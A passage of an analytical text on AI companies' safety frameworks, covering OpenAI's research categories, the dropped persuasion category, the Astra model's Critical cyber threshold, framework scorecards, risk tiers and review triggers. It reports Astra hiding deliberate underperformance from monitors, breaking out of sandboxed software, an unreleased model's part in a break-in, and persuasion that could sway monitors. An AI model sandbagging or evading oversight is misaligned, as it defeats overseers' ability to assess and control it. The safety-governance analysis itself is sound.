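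Capabilities that could cause severe harm but fail another condition can become research categories. OpenAI develops threat models and tests for these, and may promote them later. The five research categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI moved the nuclear category to this group partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Few harms are more severe, so the decision shows that OpenAI gives the other conditions considerable weight.

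In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts the nuclear decision but objects to how OpenAI treats autonomy and replication. OpenAI considered the threat models for these two risks too immature for full tracking. Mowshowitz replies that autonomy was already improving fast, and that a company cannot rely on defending only against threats it can describe in detail. He also regrets the loss of the first version's "unknown unknowns" category, which did not require anyone to identify a danger beforehand. Under the second version, OpenAI adds such a danger once someone has discovered it.

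### The removal of persuasion

The first version also tracked persuasion. A model reached the Critical threshold if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped evaluating persuasion under the framework in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk. OpenAI didn't make persuasion a research category either.

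OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit the criteria, and that many of its problems need solutions across society. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI did not say exactly which criterion persuasion fails. It had been giving its models a persuasion rating, so difficulty of measurement is not the obvious reason.

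Mowshowitz thinks the only technical ground for the decision is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He argues that persuasion could be hard to reverse because the people who would have to reverse it might be the ones the model has persuaded. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report further criticism. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming.

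An anonymous AI safety researcher defended the change to Goldman and Kahn, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a weapon. Both points are true, and monitoring real use is probably a better way to find an influence campaign than laboratory testing. But monitoring offers little protection against a model at the old Critical level, because the model might persuade the people monitoring it.

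The defence also illustrates a wider objection to the measurability condition, that it favours risks with good tests over large risks without them. Some version of the condition is hard to avoid, because without a test OpenAI would have no way to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. But the condition would be better used to choose safeguards. The grid company can't measure how persuasive its agent is, but it can require the engineer to check relay settings against an independent calculation before reading the agent's reasons for them.

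Persuasion returned to OpenAI's scope in 2026 because the EU's list of named risks includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, but describes the approach as exploratory and sets no detailed tiers for it. OpenAI still expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had its first test of a Critical threshold in August 2026. On 7 August, after a few days of internal evaluations, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the then-unreleased Astra model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)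 reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

"Cannot rule out" is a lower standard of proof than "has reached", and it suits a danger that could do severe harm before the evidence is complete. The evidence became stronger over the next three weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In assessments by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

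OpenAI released Astra two days later with its strongest cyber functions restricted, having judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. On a set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a user made ten such attempts, and each had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would get past the model's refusals is 59%, so OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. This isn't the chance of a successful attack, because OpenAI has further safeguards, including software that looks for misuse across conversations.

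It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company was still defining new security requirements while some training of Astra continued. OpenAI could reply that a halt was not yet due, because it had only failed to rule out the capability, and that the continuing work met the new requirements. Outsiders cannot settle this because the framework never specified the safeguards that would end a halt.

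The lead time was also short. OpenAI released its first model at the High cyber level in February 2026, about six months before the next threshold. A company that starts designing Critical safeguards after reaching High may not finish in time.

Astra raises a further problem for cut-offs that depend on tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol but is harder to monitor. Astra could avoid detection when testers told it to do badly on an evaluation without revealing this in its written reasoning. OpenAI's 2025 plan for such sandbagging was to use test methods that overcome it or to assume the model has the highest plausible ability. If testing becomes less reliable, developers will have to make that assumption more often and treat models as having crossed thresholds on weaker evidence.

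### How company frameworks score

While Astra tested one company's rules on one model, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' written commitments. It used 65 weighted criteria, drawn mainly from the proposal by Campos and colleagues discussed earlier, and scored each from 0% to 100%. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

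| Area | Median score | Score for combining the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score three times the median. It would gain most in governance, where mature practices exist but few companies use them. It would score lowest in analysis and evaluation, which suggests that good methods are still missing there.

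Several of the weakest results concern cut-offs. No company stated what combination of probability and severity of harm it would accept. OpenAI earned partial credit for quantifying severe harm, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of that harm it would accept. Companies scored at or near zero on looking for unknown kinds of risk. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left risks out. Safeguards against loss of control were also poorly developed, with a median score of 6%.

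The scores measure documents, so a careful company that publishes little could score lower than a careless one that promises a lot. They also measure whether a process exists, not whether it works. Some of the researchers had helped write the proposal behind the criteria, and their organisation, SaferAI, had contributed to G42's framework, which came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score. The version of Anthropic's policy they assessed is no longer in force. The exact ranking therefore deserves little weight, but anyone who reads the frameworks can easily check that the risk tolerances are missing.

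### Risk tiers and safety buffers

A workshop at the University of Oxford considered how to fill that gap. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose sorting AI systems by expected harm, with safeguards fixed in advance for each tier. They would use numerical estimates wherever possible. They consider cybersecurity a good place to start, because attacks are common and small ones should give warning of larger ones. Where the estimates are too uncertain, they would define tiers by scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions below it. They would use tiers based on capability alone only where scenarios don't work either, whereas most developers have started with capability.

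Caputo and colleagues also recommend a safety buffer, so that a measurement error doesn't put a dangerous system in too low a tier. The buffer should be larger where measurements are worse and where the potential harm is greater. Suppose the grid company will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a blackout caused by an attack. In the previous section, the top of the 90% range was about twelve times the middle estimate, so the middle estimate would have to be under about 1 in 12,000 to keep the top below the limit. If the company tested the relays and narrowed the estimate of containment failures to between 0.5% and 2%, the top would be about 3.3 times the middle, and a middle estimate of 1 in 3,300 would be low enough. Better measurement can therefore save the company from buying a safeguard it doesn't need.

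Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and the public should decide how much risk society accepts, since a company might choose a limit that suits it. They would still rely on companies for much of the technical assessment. Competition can also push companies to loosen the limits they set for themselves. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its own safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. These conditions are useful, but the total risk could still grow, as it could with DeepMind's comparisons with its rivals.

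### When to reopen the scope

A cut-off reflects what the analyst knew when setting it. Caputo and colleagues would classify a system before and during training, before release, and again after release if people find ways to get more capability from it or a skilled new attacker appears. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a yearly review of the whole framework and a check every six months on whether reports on the company's most capable models need updating. Scheduled reviews prevent neglect, but Astra went from "cannot rule out" to release in less than four weeks, so an analyst also needs to define events that trigger a review between scheduled dates.

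A crossed threshold is the easiest trigger to specify, but it can come too late. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is met when a generation of progress takes about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Mowshowitz points out that at least three generations of models would have passed before OpenAI could confirm the result. OpenAI regards this test as a lagging indicator. The other, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", is a leading indicator but also a very high bar.

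An incident can show that the scope was too narrow even if no model has crossed a threshold. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its strongest models and their largest training runs. Afterwards it extended monitoring to all training and testing that involved tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. The extra checks use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

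A changed forecast should reopen the analysis, even if no harm has occurred and no threshold has been crossed. Anthropic did this in November 2026. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. Five days earlier, METR had estimated a doubling in Anthropic's pace.

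Acting on expected progress gives Anthropic time to prepare, which OpenAI's lagging indicator would not. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. A company could declare such a threshold crossed early out of caution, or delay doing so by forecasting slower progress. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Developers who use forecasts as triggers should therefore publish them in advance, so that others can compare them with what happens.

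The remaining trigger is a failed assumption, which is the easiest to miss because nothing visible has to happen. METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* gives an example. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. It based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

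A low risk rating is weaker evidence of safety when the method often misses high risks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the method never raises a false alarm. If the method detects a high risk 90% of the time, a low rating reduces that chance to about 1%. If it detects a high risk only half the time, a low rating reduces the chance to about 5%. METR's conclusion will also go out of date, because it depends on the limited capabilities of Anthropic's models, which keep improving. Each more capable model needs a new assessment, even if it passes the same tests.

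OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* offers a practical way to handle such assumptions. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so would no longer hold. The grid company could do the same for each entry in its register, and add a step it can take before the review is finished.

| Trigger | Example on the grid | What to reopen | What to do meanwhile |
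|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed threshold | A model on public sale reaches a developer's critical cyber level | Threat models for criminal groups | Stop the agent from reading outside email |
| Incident | Another company's copy of the agent gets past a software filter | Hazard analysis of the agent's permissions | Suspend its authority to adjust generators |
| Changed forecast | The median date for a dangerous capability moves from 15 years away to two | Order of work and lead times | Start the quickest safeguards |
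| Failed assumption | Engineers find that the agent's advice has weakened the relay settings | Every estimate that treats the relays as independent | Restore the old settings and keep the agent out of updates |

A company can also revise its cut-offs to avoid acting on them. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability. The final framework, published in August, no longer included them. xAI may have had good technical reasons, but unless a company explains such a change, outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting its thresholds or avoiding them. OpenAI has promised to publish a justification within 30 days of any material update to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. When a change loosens a cut-off, the company should publish its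 explanation before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one.
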